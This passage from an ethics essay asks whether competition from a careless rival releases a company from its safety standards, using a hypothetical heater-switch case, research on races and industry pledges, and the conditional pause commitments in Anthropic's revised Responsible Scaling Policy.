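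Two checks suggest that the garages were competing for customers, not just learning tricks from their neighbours. First, 442 facilities tested only vehicles belonging to their own organisation, such as a city government or a university, so they had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of facilities nearby. Second, the rules made it easier to fake a pass for cars from model year 2000 or earlier. Competition raised the pass rates of those cars but had almost no effect on newer ones. New garages, which had the fewest regular customers, responded to competitors about four times as strongly as established ones. But the researchers warn that their results do not definitively show cause, because other things may affect both where garages open and how many cars they pass.

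Carmakers seem to behave similarly. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research linking more cheating on emissions to fiercer competition, measured by a carmaker's market share and the number of similar models on sale.

That conduct was illegal too, and it's hard to know which way this distorts the comparison. Some garages hold back for fear of losing their licence, so a lawful saving might spread faster. On the other hand, a company that does the legal minimum doesn't have to hide it, as a lawbreaker does, so its customers can react.

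Bennett and colleagues cite two findings from earlier research that are legally closer to Birch's case. Liver-transplant centres that faced competition put patients in intensive care unnecessarily, to move them up the waiting list. This was dishonest but within the centres' legal discretion. When a third agency began to rate bonds, ratings rose, which pleased the companies that paid for them and made the ratings less accurate. But both practices misled somebody, so we can learn little from them about a company that prints "no cut-off switch" on the box.

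Experiments give weaker support to the idea that competition lowers standards. In *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023), 45 research teams each designed an online experiment on the question. The organisers randomly assigned each of 18,123 participants to one design, and to a version of it with or without competition. Overall, competition made behaviour worse by about 0.085 standard deviations, a small effect. Four designs showed clear harm and one a clear improvement. The results varied so much that, if the true effects follow a bell curve, people would behave better under competition in about three designs out of ten. The researchers found no convincing effect in the half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly.

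These participants were individuals making decisions for small sums, and none of them could go bankrupt. Competition may lower a trade's standards without making anyone behave worse, if careful companies close and careless ones survive. An experiment lasting a few minutes wouldn't show this effect, but it would appear in a market like New York's, where 20% of the testing facilities stopped testing during the four years, though those weren't necessarily the strict ones.

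### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, give a simple mathematical model of how one competitor can push another into taking risks. They designed it for teams racing to build the first powerful AI, but they say it also applies to other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage. It works as follows:

- Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
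- Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and ends in disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is the "enmity" between the teams. At 0 they don't mind who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

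Suppose that team A has a capability of 0.9 and team B has 0.6, that both know this, and that their enmity is 0.5. If A had no competitor, it would choose complete safety. Suppose instead that A tries a safety level of 0.8, which gives it a score of 0.1. B can beat this with any safety level below 0.5. B can expect a value of almost 0.5 if it wins with a safety level just under 0.5, but only 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, if it lets A win. So B lowers its safety level and takes the lead.

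A would now rather go slightly below 0.8 than lose, which gives B a reason to go lower too. They continue until A reaches 0.6. To beat that, B would have to go below 0.3, and would then expect less than 0.3 from winning. Letting A win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to B, so B gains nothing by cutting further. A wins, with a 40% chance of disaster.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A's lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 0.5, so its safety is 0.6. If the enmity were 1, A's safety would fall to 0.3. If the teams were equally capable, neither would take any precautions.

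A never loses the race in this example. Its only possible complaint against B is that B made precautions too expensive, which B did without ever finishing a project of its own. That complaint looks weak because A gave in to the pressure, as did the candy makers who copied Keppel.

The model makes the strong assumptions that there is only one winner, that less safety always means more speed, and that both teams work out their best choices correctly. Heater makers can share a market, so Birch's price puts less pressure on Alder than B puts on A. However, a disaster in the model is as bad for the team that causes it as for everyone else, whereas in the example of the flats a fire in a Birch heater doesn't harm Birch. In that respect, Birch has less reason to be careful than B. The model also has no legal minimum, so it can't show whether one would help.

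One of its surprising results is that more information can raise the chance of disaster. Suppose that two teams are each equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 1, and that the enmity is 1. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is a half. If both know everything, it rises to two-thirds, because close rivals then know how close they are. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, finds that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms that share a risk of disaster to keep to a safe pace. It also finds that the firms race indefinitely if the risk is low but not if it is high.

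Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race of this kind. They paired participants online, had each play a company developing a technology, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In every round, a player chose "Safe", which moved the company forward one step, or "Unsafe", which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would lose everything they had earned. The researchers capped that chance at 10%, 60% or 90%.

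Both predictions the researchers had registered in advance failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. They then looked for other patterns. Among players who were level with their opponent and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks.

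This is roughly what Alder's directors would expect, but Fernández Domingos and Han describe the findings as exploratory and don't claim to have shown what caused each choice. Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show how people would have behaved without one. The players also risked only their own earnings, and someone who gambles with her own money may be much more careful when a neighbour's flat is at risk.

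### Buyers who pay for safety

A careful company may lose fewer sales than these findings suggest, because some buyers will pay for protection even when it benefits somebody else. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) set up a laboratory market in which the cheaper way of making a product harmed third parties and a more expensive way reduced the harm. In their Swiss study, many buyers and sellers persistently chose the less harmful product, which sold at a higher price. Such buyers would help Alder if they knew which heater had the switch.

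Alder's loss is smaller than 80,000 if some customers chose its heater only because Birch's had no switch. Suppose that 1,000 people did so, and would have bought from Birch if it had sold a heater with a switch for 49. Birch's decision to leave out the switch then gained Alder 1,000 sales, which reduces Alder's net loss to 7,000 sales, or 70,000. A company that advertises its precautions should count such sales when it calculates its loss.

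Willingness to pay also depends on what people can afford. In another laboratory market, Bartling, Valero and Weber found that raising buyers' incomes increased the share of socially responsible purchases. If the same is true of heaters, Alder will lose more sales in a year when tenants are short of money, even though Birch is selling the same heater as before. Even if Birch isn't to blame for the tenants' wages, the missing switch can be one of several causes under the method of comparison, and Alder would still have kept those sales if Birch had fitted one.

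Careful companies may also gain if a rival's carelessness is discovered. *Racing to the Precipice* leaves out this possibility, but *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes it. In that model, two teams share a market in proportion to their speed, and a team that ignores safety may be found out and earn nothing. Suppose the careless team works twice as fast, so it gets two-thirds of the market unless it is found out, in which case the careful team gets all of it. The careful team can expect to earn more than its rival if the chance of discovery is above one in four, before subtracting the cost of its precautions.

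For heaters, exposure would probably mean a fire. If one of Birch's heaters burned down a flat, some of the 8,000 buyers might return to Alder, and Alder would have to subtract the profit on those sales from its loss. But a fire could also put people off portable heaters altogether. Even on the higher estimate of the risk, Birch's 10,000 heaters will probably not cause a fire.

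## What a voluntary safety commitment adds

If Birch had promised Alder that it would include a switch, Alder could complain without proving how many fires the switch prevents or which customers would have left anyway. But companies rarely promise their rivals anything. They adopt policies, issue statements and sign pledges, and it often isn't clear whom they are addressing.

Suppose Birch decides in January to fit the switch and drops it in September to save the 6. The strength of Alder's complaint depends on what Birch did in January. From the weakest basis for complaint to the strongest, Birch may have adopted an internal policy, made a public announcement, pledged to fit the switch if other makers did, signed a joint pledge with them, or made a contract.

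### A policy and an announcement

An internal policy gives Alder no claim on Birch. In *Joint Commitment*, Gilbert (2015) describes a woman, Sophia, who decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso and then absent-mindedly walks the other way. Sophia has made a mistake by her own standard, but she could have changed her mind whenever she liked. If Birch's directors record their decision in the minutes and tell only their staff, they may owe it to one another to follow the policy until they change it, but they don't owe this to Alder and can drop the policy without notice. If Alder hears about the policy from a former Birch engineer and plans around it, it does so at its own risk. The minutes could still embarrass Birch, because if they mention a scorched carpet, Birch can hardly say later that it knew of no danger.

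A public announcement is less simple. Suppose Birch issues a press release stating that all its heaters will have a cut-off switch from this winter. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that promises bind because they give people an assurance they want. Lewinsohn (2021), in *Limited Assurance*, quotes his principle of fidelity in full. Applied to the heaters, its conditions come to this:

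- Birch intentionally leads Alder to expect that it will fit the switch unless Alder agrees otherwise.
- Birch knows that Alder wants to be assured of this.
- Birch aims to give Alder that assurance, and has good reason to think it has succeeded.
- All this is in the open, so each company knows what the other knows and intends.

If these conditions hold and Birch has no special justification, it must fit the switch unless Alder releases it. This is true even if Alder did nothing as a result of Birch's commitment. *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (Pomona College, 2023) describes one of Scanlon's examples, in which a man asks you to promise not to reveal an embarrassing secret. You owe him your silence even though he would have done nothing differently without your promise.

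The press release probably fails the first condition. Birch wrote it to attract buyers, and nothing in it suggests that Alder has a say. It may also fail the second. If Alder advertises the only heater with a switch, Birch's announcement is bad for Alder, which would be glad to see Birch go back on it. Roth points out that if a promise binds only once the other party accepts it, that party has significant control over whether the obligation exists, which largely solves the problem of unwelcome promises. Alder's directors will want Birch's assurance only if they care about fires or fear that a cheaper rival will force them to drop their own switch.

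Even a private assurance may not create an obligation. Lewinsohn imagines a student, Jacob, whose father is afraid that he will join the army. Without promising anything, Jacob reassures his father by giving his reasons for not joining: he objects to the war, has bad shins, and plans to go to university with the person he loves. Then the relationship ends, his opinion of the war changes, he finds boots that protect his legs, and he decides to enlist. Lewinsohn thinks that Jacob would owe it to his father not to enlist if he had promised, but that his reassurance creates no such obligation, even though he seems to have met all of Scanlon's conditions.

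A defender of Scanlon could say that Jacob only led his father to expect that he wouldn't enlist unless his reasons changed. Lewinsohn replies that Jacob was openly trying to stop his father worrying, which required more than a conditional expectation. Besides, a promise reassures people only if they assume the promisor will keep it. If every such assumption became a condition, someone who promised not to enlist would be committed only to not enlisting unless he broke his promise.

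If Lewinsohn is right, many corporate statements are not binding, because they resemble what Jacob told his father. When Birch announces that it believes in safe homes and that insurers like switches, it gives people reasons to expect a switch but does not promise one.

Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, raises a different objection, that Scanlon's theory wrongly implies that some people can't make binding promises. A company with a bad record might be in that position. If Birch has already broken three pledges, Birch has little reason to think a fourth will reassure Alder. Yet if Birch gives Alder its word, and Alder accepts it despite its doubts, Birch does seem to owe Alder the switch. So whether Alder accepted the promise may matter more than whether Alder believed it.

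### Reliance and deception

Even if Birch promised nothing, Alder may have a complaint if it spent money because of Birch's announcement. Suppose Alder had planned to drop its own switch, but after reading Birch's press release it spent 30,000 on machinery to keep fitting switches. According to the Pomona College notes, the principle of fidelity requires people to do what they led others to expect, whereas Scanlon's other principles also let them give a warning or pay compensation. Under those other principles, Birch could have withdrawn by warning Alder before it bought the machinery. After the purchase, Birch could settle the matter by paying Alder the 30,000, or whatever part of it was wasted. Birch would not have to keep fitting the switch, or pay Alder the profit on sales it lost because Birch left the switch out.

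Even this complaint is rather weak if Birch did nothing to encourage Alder. Companies constantly plan around their rivals' announcements, usually at their own risk. A company that builds a factory because its rival is leaving the business can't object if the rival decides to stay. Gilbert mentions someone who regularly gives food to a homeless person and may have a moral commitment to continue because that person now relies on it. But the homeless person has few alternatives, whereas Alder could have asked Birch for a firm undertaking. The complaint is much stronger if Birch's managing director spoke at a trade fair and urged the other makers to invest in switches because Birch was going to.

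Alder has a different complaint if Birch deceives buyers. If Birch stops fitting the switch but leaves the claim on its boxes, buyers will choose its heater believing it is as safe as Alder's. This wrongs the buyers first, but Alder also loses sales because of it, and false advertising law may let Alder sue. Alder has this complaint even if it never believed the claim, wanted the switch or spent anything because of the claim.

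Birch can therefore withdraw a public announcement, but it should do so just as publicly, and before it sells any heaters without the switch. A notice on its website in August won't reach someone who reads the commitment on an old box in October.

### Pledges that involve other companies

Suppose Birch instead announces that it will fit the switch if the other four makers do. This is closer to an offer, since Birch is asking for something in return. Scanlon thinks it is wrong to get people to do something by misleading them into thinking you will do what they want in return, even if you promise nothing. If the other makers start paying 6 a heater to meet Birch's condition, and Birch never meant to join them, Birch has wronged them in this way.

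If Birch was sincere and later changed its mind, it can withdraw by telling the others before they act. Once they have met the condition, a warning comes too late to prevent their costs, and they have a good argument that Birch owes them the switch. Alder may be an exception. If it was already fitting switches and would have continued whatever Birch said, it gave nothing in response to the offer.

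A joint pledge creates a more definite relationship. Suppose that all five makers sign a statement that each will fit a switch to every heater it sells. Gilbert's *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (2022) gives the example of José and Marta, who are walking to the bank together when José stops. Marta is in a position to demand that he keep walking, and to rebuke him if he doesn't, which isn't obviously true of a passer-by. José also can't end the walk just by announcing that he is going home, because he needs Marta's agreement. Gilbert's explanation is that the two are jointly committed. People commit themselves jointly when each openly expresses readiness to do so and they all know that the others have. Marta can make demands of José and rebuke him because she helped to decide what they would both do.

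On this account, Alder could demand the switch in the spring, while Birch was still thinking of dropping it. This holds even if Birch signed reluctantly and hoped the scheme would fail. Gilbert points out that Marta and José would still be jointly committed to getting to the bank even if Marta secretly planned to start a quarrel halfway there and José secretly planned to complain about his knee.

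Birch also can't leave simply by giving notice, unless the five had an understanding that members could. Gilbert allows for such understandings. In her example, Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and walks with him for as long as it suits them both, so Patty can stop whenever she likes. A pledge that lets any member leave after three months' notice falls between the two walks.

Gilbert thinks people can jointly commit themselves to bad goals and still have the standing to rebuke one another for backing out, although they probably shouldn't issue the rebuke. The members of a price-fixing cartel could rebuke a member that cut its prices, even though the cut benefited the public. So Alder's standing to rebuke Birch doesn't prove that Birch did something morally wrong, and Gilbert sets aside the question of whether morality requires people to keep their joint commitments. This gap is fairly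 easy to fill in the case of the switch. The five companies have a decent goal, and four of them have been paying for it because each had the others' word.

Five makers who sign the same page may also be making only five separate announcements. There would be better evidence of a joint commitment if one maker had refused to sign until the rest had, or if they had argued for weeks about which heaters to include.

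A contract makes a commitment enforceable in court. If Birch agrees by contract with Alder to fit switches for three years, it owes them to Alder, Alder can sue, and Birch may leave only on the terms they agreed. But a contract can also leave Alder with less to resent. If the contract lets Birch leave by paying 50,000 and Birch does so, Alder has received what it bargained for. Companies also often make such contracts with parties other than their competitors. If Birch agrees with a testing laboratory to fit switches in return for the right to use a safety mark, it owes the switches to the laboratory, and Alder is again an outsider.

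### If nobody took up the pledge

Suppose Birch announced the switch, but Alder didn't want an assurance and didn't change its plans, and nobody signed anything with Birch. Alder then has no complaint based on a promise, reliance or a joint commitment. It can still complain of deception, because that depends on what the buyers believed. If Birch dropped the switch openly and changed its boxes, Alder loses that complaint too.

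Alder is then left with whatever complaint it had before the announcement, based on the heater's danger. The abandoned pledge may be useful evidence for that complaint, because a company that has told the public every heater ought to have a switch will find it awkward to argue that nobody could have expected it to fit one.

### The company that never signs

Birch might avoid all this by not signing. The other four makers would form a scheme and fit their switches, landlords would come to trust portable heaters, and Birch would sell cheaper ones in the same buildings. Nash, writing about trade associations' environmental codes, notes that companies can enjoy many of an association's collective benefits without joining.

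The signatories would probably appeal to fair play. Birch would reply that it declined the scheme, and that four companies can't create a duty for a fifth by signing an agreement. This fully answers any complaint based on a promise or a joint commitment, since Birch made neither. It doesn't quite answer the appeal to fair play, which doesn't require a promise, although the landlords' trust is a benefit that Birch can't easily refuse. Cornell draws a useful contrast with promising. Someone who makes a false promise deliberately takes advantage of a definite practice, and it may be less clear that a competitor does so.

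How Birch uses the landlords' trust therefore matters. If its salespeople show landlords the trade's excellent fire statistics, which are excellent because other companies pay for switches, Birch is deliberately using a scheme it refused to join. The signatories then have a reasonable complaint, though Birch's refusal still weakens it somewhat. If Birch prints on every box that it is not a member and that the heater has no switch, it has done about as much as it can to refuse the scheme's benefit. It may still be wronging the family upstairs, who don't lose their claim to protection because Birch turned down an agreement with other companies.

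A company can also have good reasons for not signing. American nuclear plants belong to a voluntary safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that several reactor startups are reluctant to join. Only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's supplier programme. An adviser to one of the other eight said it was too early to commit fully to rules developed for much larger reactors when the company did not yet know how the government would regulate small ones.

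The established operators can answer that an accident at a startup would damage them all. INPO's founders assumed that one accident could ruin the whole industry. But fair play would only require the startups to show similar restraint, so a startup that is just as careful without signing the commitment takes advantage of nobody.

### How industry pledges have performed

Companies can also sign a safety commitment without showing much restraint. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association began its Responsible Care programme in 1989. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14%, and an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices.

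King and Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that members did not clean up faster than other companies. They studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with the amount expected for a facility of its size in its part of the industry. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than the rest. In two of the four statistical models, members improved significantly more slowly than non-members. In the other two, which controlled for fixed differences between companies or facilities, the gap was not significant, partly because so few companies joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but more confident that it did not help its members improve faster.

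The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. Progress sped up after 1989, but mainly among the companies that had not signed. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outsiders' attention to those companies. They also warn that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully, and may have done better on matters the study did not measure, such as accidents.

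A member that had worked hard to keep the pledge would have found it difficult to accuse another of breaking it. One code included a commitment to "ongoing reduction" of waste but did not specify an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

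By 2002, the chemical industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system and introduced a compulsory security programme that outsiders verify, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Lenox told the newspaper that the industry had become cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

INPO has a better reputation. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees gives it much of the credit for the changes in nuclear safety after Three Mile Island. The GAO, Congress's auditor, noted in *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) that INPO had no legal authority over the operators, but it could put a good deal of pressure on them. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, says this pressure came from numerical grades, confidential reports, the rest of the industry and the effect on insurance rates. According to King and Lenox, INPO twice gave its own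 assessment to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. They add that INPO had fewer members than Responsible Care, and that regulation had reduced competition between INPO's members.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it from the start, according to a document published by the NRC, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, says in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) that the operators' own staff deserve most of the credit. Nuclear operators also have an unusually strong financial reason to be careful. Place puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at roughly $10 million. An operator that follows INPO's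 advice may therefore save money, whereas Alder spends 6 a heater to prevent fires in other people's flats.

### What a pledge should contain

If the five heater makers want a breach to count as a wrong to the other companies, and not merely a disappointment to the public, they should write that each company promises each of the others to fit the switch, and list the companies by name. "We are committed to safety" is not addressed to anyone. The companies can make a separate promise to users, so that nobody thinks they may agree among themselves to give up the users' protection.

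They should also state what each company must do in terms an outsider could check. A promise to keep improving safety risks the trouble that Responsible Care had. It would be better to specify that every portable heater will switch itself off within five seconds of tipping over, because anyone with a heater and a watch could then prove a breach.

The notice period should reflect how far ahead the companies plan. If Alder orders its switches a year in advance and Birch gives three months' notice, Alder is left with nine months of parts it might not otherwise have bought. A company that gives the agreed notice and leaves has not broken the pledge, so the others have no complaint based on the pledge. If the makers want to be able to object to such departures, they shouldn't allow members to leave simply by giving notice.

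The pledge also needs terms for release. Without them, on Gilbert's account, nobody can leave unless the others agree. One stubborn company could then hold Birch to a switch that everybody else had come to think useless. The makers could instead let any three members release another for a stated period, with published reasons.

The makers are poor judges of one another, since each gains when a rival looks careless and all of them may prefer to keep a scandal quiet. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes evaluate their members clearly and impartially, often through third parties. He adds that these programmes rely on outside pressure, such as the threat of regulation, and give members somewhere to negotiate new rules. For heaters, a laboratory could buy ten of each company's products from ordinary shops every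 year, test them and publish the results. Publication would also help a company such as Alder learn of breaches it could then complain about.

Competition law limits how far rivals may go in such agreements. King and Lenox say that antitrust rules often restrict the penalties companies can impose on one another for breaking a collective agreement, which is one reason they give for the chemical association's weak control over its members. The heater makers would risk breaking competition law if they also agreed to charge at least 50 to cover the cost of the switch, or if they persuaded shops not to stock Birch's heaters, much as the tea shipowners tried to shut out Mogul. They would be safer if they agreed only on the switch, set their prices independently, and let the laboratory decide who may use the safety mark. Even then, they would be removing a cheaper heater that some people might have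 wanted, so they should expect a regulator to ask how many fires the switch prevents.

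## Whether a rival's lower standards release a company from its own

After a year of competing with Birch at a price of 45, Alder earns 5 on each heater and could earn 11 by dropping the switch. One of its directors argues that Birch has wronged Alder, so Alder no longer has to be more careful than Birch.

Even if Birch wronged Alder, that doesn't release Alder from its own standards. If Alder has a duty to fit the switch, it owes that duty to the people who use its heaters and to their neighbours. Birch can't cancel it, any more than a burglar can cancel the rent his victim owes a landlord. The family upstairs did nothing to Alder and may never have heard of Birch. If Alder dropped the switch to make up for its lost sales, it would put them at risk because of what Birch did.

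Alder may still be free to stop fitting the switch at some point. On the lower estimate of the risk, it may never have had a duty to fit the switch, and could have dropped it before Birch came along. Birch's conduct may also change the facts that Alder has to consider, such as whether it can stay in business. But Alder then has to argue from those facts, because its grievance against Birch gives it no further reason to drop the switch.

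### Release, justification and excuse

The director might mean that Alder no longer has the duty, that it still has the duty but may now lower its standards, or that people shouldn't blame it much for lowering them. These are claims of release, justification and excuse respectively, and each needs different evidence.

Whether a company is released from a duty depends on whom it owes the duty to. Suppose the five heater makers have promised one another to pay 4,000 a year each towards a testing laboratory, and Birch stops paying. Alder can reasonably say that it no longer owes it to Birch to pay, but the other three makers, who still pay, may hold Alder to its promise. If all five agree to close the laboratory, nobody has to pay. A joint pledge to fit switches works the same way, but only for what the makers owe one another. When the pledge lapses, Alder still has whatever duty it had to users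 and neighbours before it signed.

A justification would show that Alder does nothing wrong, all things considered, by lowering its standards. The simplest one, that keeping its standards achieves nothing because people will buy unsafe heaters anyway, is usually false. Birch's heaters don't make Alder's any less safe. If Alder still sells 4,000 heaters a year, and each switch prevents 9 of expected damage (the higher estimate), its switches prevent 36,000 of damage at a cost of 24,000. The argument would be more plausible if the standards protected something one company can't sustain alone, such as landlords' confidence in portable heaters.

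Even if a rival would have caused the same harm, that may not release a company from its own standards. A shopkeeper who sells fireworks to a ten-year-old might truthfully say that the shop next door would have sold them if he hadn't. Someone who judges acts only by their results may accept that excuse, but many people would still hold the shopkeeper responsible if the child got hurt.

Alder has a better argument if keeping the switch would make things worse. Suppose it will have to close if it keeps the switch, and its 4,000 customers will then buy from Birch, which adds 36,000 a year to the expected damage. Alder could instead fit the simpler cut-out, which costs 1 and prevents three-quarters of the fires. At a price of 45, it would earn 10 a heater, and the expected damage from its heaters would be 9,000 a year. The family upstairs is better off if Alder does this than if it closes, so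 Alder can defend the change to the people it puts at risk.

But this justifies removing only the cut-out. Alder can't also remove another safety feature to earn 11 instead of 10 and say that its survival required it. It should also be able to show an independent accountant why it would otherwise close, because directors who stand to earn another 5 a heater will easily believe a gloomy forecast.

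If Alder offers an excuse, it admits that it acted wrongly. Suppose its bank demands repayment of a loan by Friday, and the directors ship 500 heaters without switches so that they can pay the staff. People may not blame them much, but Alder still ought to warn the buyers, fit the switches as soon as it can and pay for any fires in the meantime. The excuse will be weaker in the third year, when Alder has had time to find another bank. The candy makers who copied Keppel to keep their customers perhaps had such an excuse, but it did not help the children who bought their candy.

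### "Everyone's doing it"

The business ethicist Ronald Green argued in 1991 that "everyone's doing it" can sometimes morally justify behaviour that is widespread but less than ideal. He had in mind managers whose competitors leave them with hard choices. He proposed five conditions for when the claim succeeds and tested them on typical business cases. He called the conditions *prima facie*, meaning that other moral considerations can still outweigh a justification that meets them.

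In *Green and Everybody's Doing It* (1991), Richard De George was sceptical of the "everybody's doing it" argument. He points out that children often try it on their parents, without success, and that business people use it to defend paying bribes in countries where others pay them. He also recalls that Abraham asked God to spare Sodom and Gomorrah if ten just men lived there, but did not suggest that anybody was just because he behaved like everyone else. Green defended his view in a reply, *Everyone's Doing It* (1991).

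De George's examples are strongest where an act does the same harm however many people do it. But if other professors all write glowing references, employers learn to discount them, and a professor who writes a measured one will mislead the employer and harm the student. Because the others have changed what a reference means, the professor has a reason to write as they do beyond the fact that they do it.

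A missing switch is mostly like the bribes. A fire does the same damage whether one company leaves out the switch or five do. If no heater had a switch and everyone knew it, buyers might watch their heaters more closely, which would reduce the risk somewhat. The neighbours could do little about the risk either way. Alder also can't say that everyone is doing it when only Birch has dropped the switch.

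Alder is under more pressure when more of its rivals are careless. It may lose some sales to one such rival and survive, but with four it may have to choose between closing and fitting the cheaper cut-out. In that case, the danger of closure supports the justification for fitting it, and the popularity of the practice matters only because it creates that danger.

### What Alder may do instead

If Birch has wronged Alder, Alder should seek its remedy from Birch. It can write to complain, ask Birch to fit the switch in future, and request an apology. It can also ask Birch to pay for the part of its loss that the missing switch caused (80,000 of the 100,000 in the earlier example). A court probably wouldn't award the money, but it would still be proper for Alder to ask.

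Alder can also publish what it knows, including any test results that embarrass Alder itself. It doesn't have to have been wronged to do this, but what it publishes has to be accurate. If Alder announces that Birch's heaters burn down houses when nobody knows how often they do, Birch has a complaint against Alder.

Regulation would help Alder more than either of these. A law that required a switch would raise Birch's unit cost to 40, and the family upstairs would be safer whichever heater the tenant below bought. Since Alder would profit from the law, it should disclose that when it lobbies. It should also ask for a standard that any adequate device can meet. If it asks for one that only its own patented switch can meet, legislators have good reason to suspect that it cares more about reducing Birch's sales than about preventing fires.

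Suppose that Alder left out the switch for a month two years ago, when money was short, and told nobody. Courts have the defence of unclean hands for such situations, but the moral effect of the lapse depends on what Alder is asking for. Its directors are badly placed to criticise Birch's indifference to fires until they admit what they did. The lapse does less to weaken their claim for lost profit, because it doesn't make Birch's conduct any easier to justify. If Birch lost sales during that month, it might have its own claim, and the two companies could subtract one loss from the other.

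Lapses of a different kind hardly affect a company's complaint. Alder may be slow to pay its suppliers and still have a fair complaint about the switch. If Alder responds to Birch by dropping its own switch, it is in the same position as the candy makers who gave in, but only for later sales. The neighbours keep their complaints against both companies throughout.

### Anthropic and the commitment to pause

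Companies that build advanced AI face a version of Alder's problem. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a voluntary policy that describes the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. Each policy also addresses competitors that take fewer precautions.

In October 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy matched capability levels with the measures needed to keep risk acceptable, and that Anthropic committed to pausing development if necessary. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has amended it several times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, explains that the old commitment applied "without regard to whether other frontier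 AI developers would do the same". Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Some of its commitments now depend on its competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or that set off a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Anthropic undertakes the following:

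- If it has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall precautions, and delay if it has to.
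- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost, it will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these covers a competitor that is close behind and careless, as Birch is. The commitment about careful competitors applies only if all of them are careful, so a single careless one suspends it. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and adds in its log of policy changes that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). That freedom doesn't assure anyone that it will pause, just as Alder's freedom to fit a switch didn't assure the family upstairs that it would.

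Anthropic offers a justification that resembles Alder's fear of closure, but doesn't claim that careless rivals release it from any obligation. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine, as quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". His remark sounds more like the claim that holding out achieves nothing.

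The argument about making things worse is the stronger of these, but it depends on two predictions. Anthropic would have to lose much of its influence by pausing, and that influence would have to reduce the risk by more than Anthropic's own models add to it. Anthropic's leaders would be making both predictions about their own company, and the policy contains some protection against wishful thinking. The board and a separate trust that appoints some of its members must approve any decision to go ahead in which the dangers that other companies' models pose anyway play a major role. Where Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies on this reasoning, it must also report how its precautions compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

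In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists a commitment not to go ahead where that would be dangerous among those Anthropic abandoned, and asks how far the company broke its promises. Anthropic's defenders can point out that it had always reserved the power to revise the policy. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic even said it might lower its requirements if another developer reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Critics answer that the old policy read as an unconditional promise, and that if the promise depended on rivals doing the same, Anthropic could have said so plainly. Both points seem right. The reservation makes it harder to say that Anthropic broke its word, but people who read the main commitment and missed the exception had some reason to feel misled.

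### Clauses that let a developer do less

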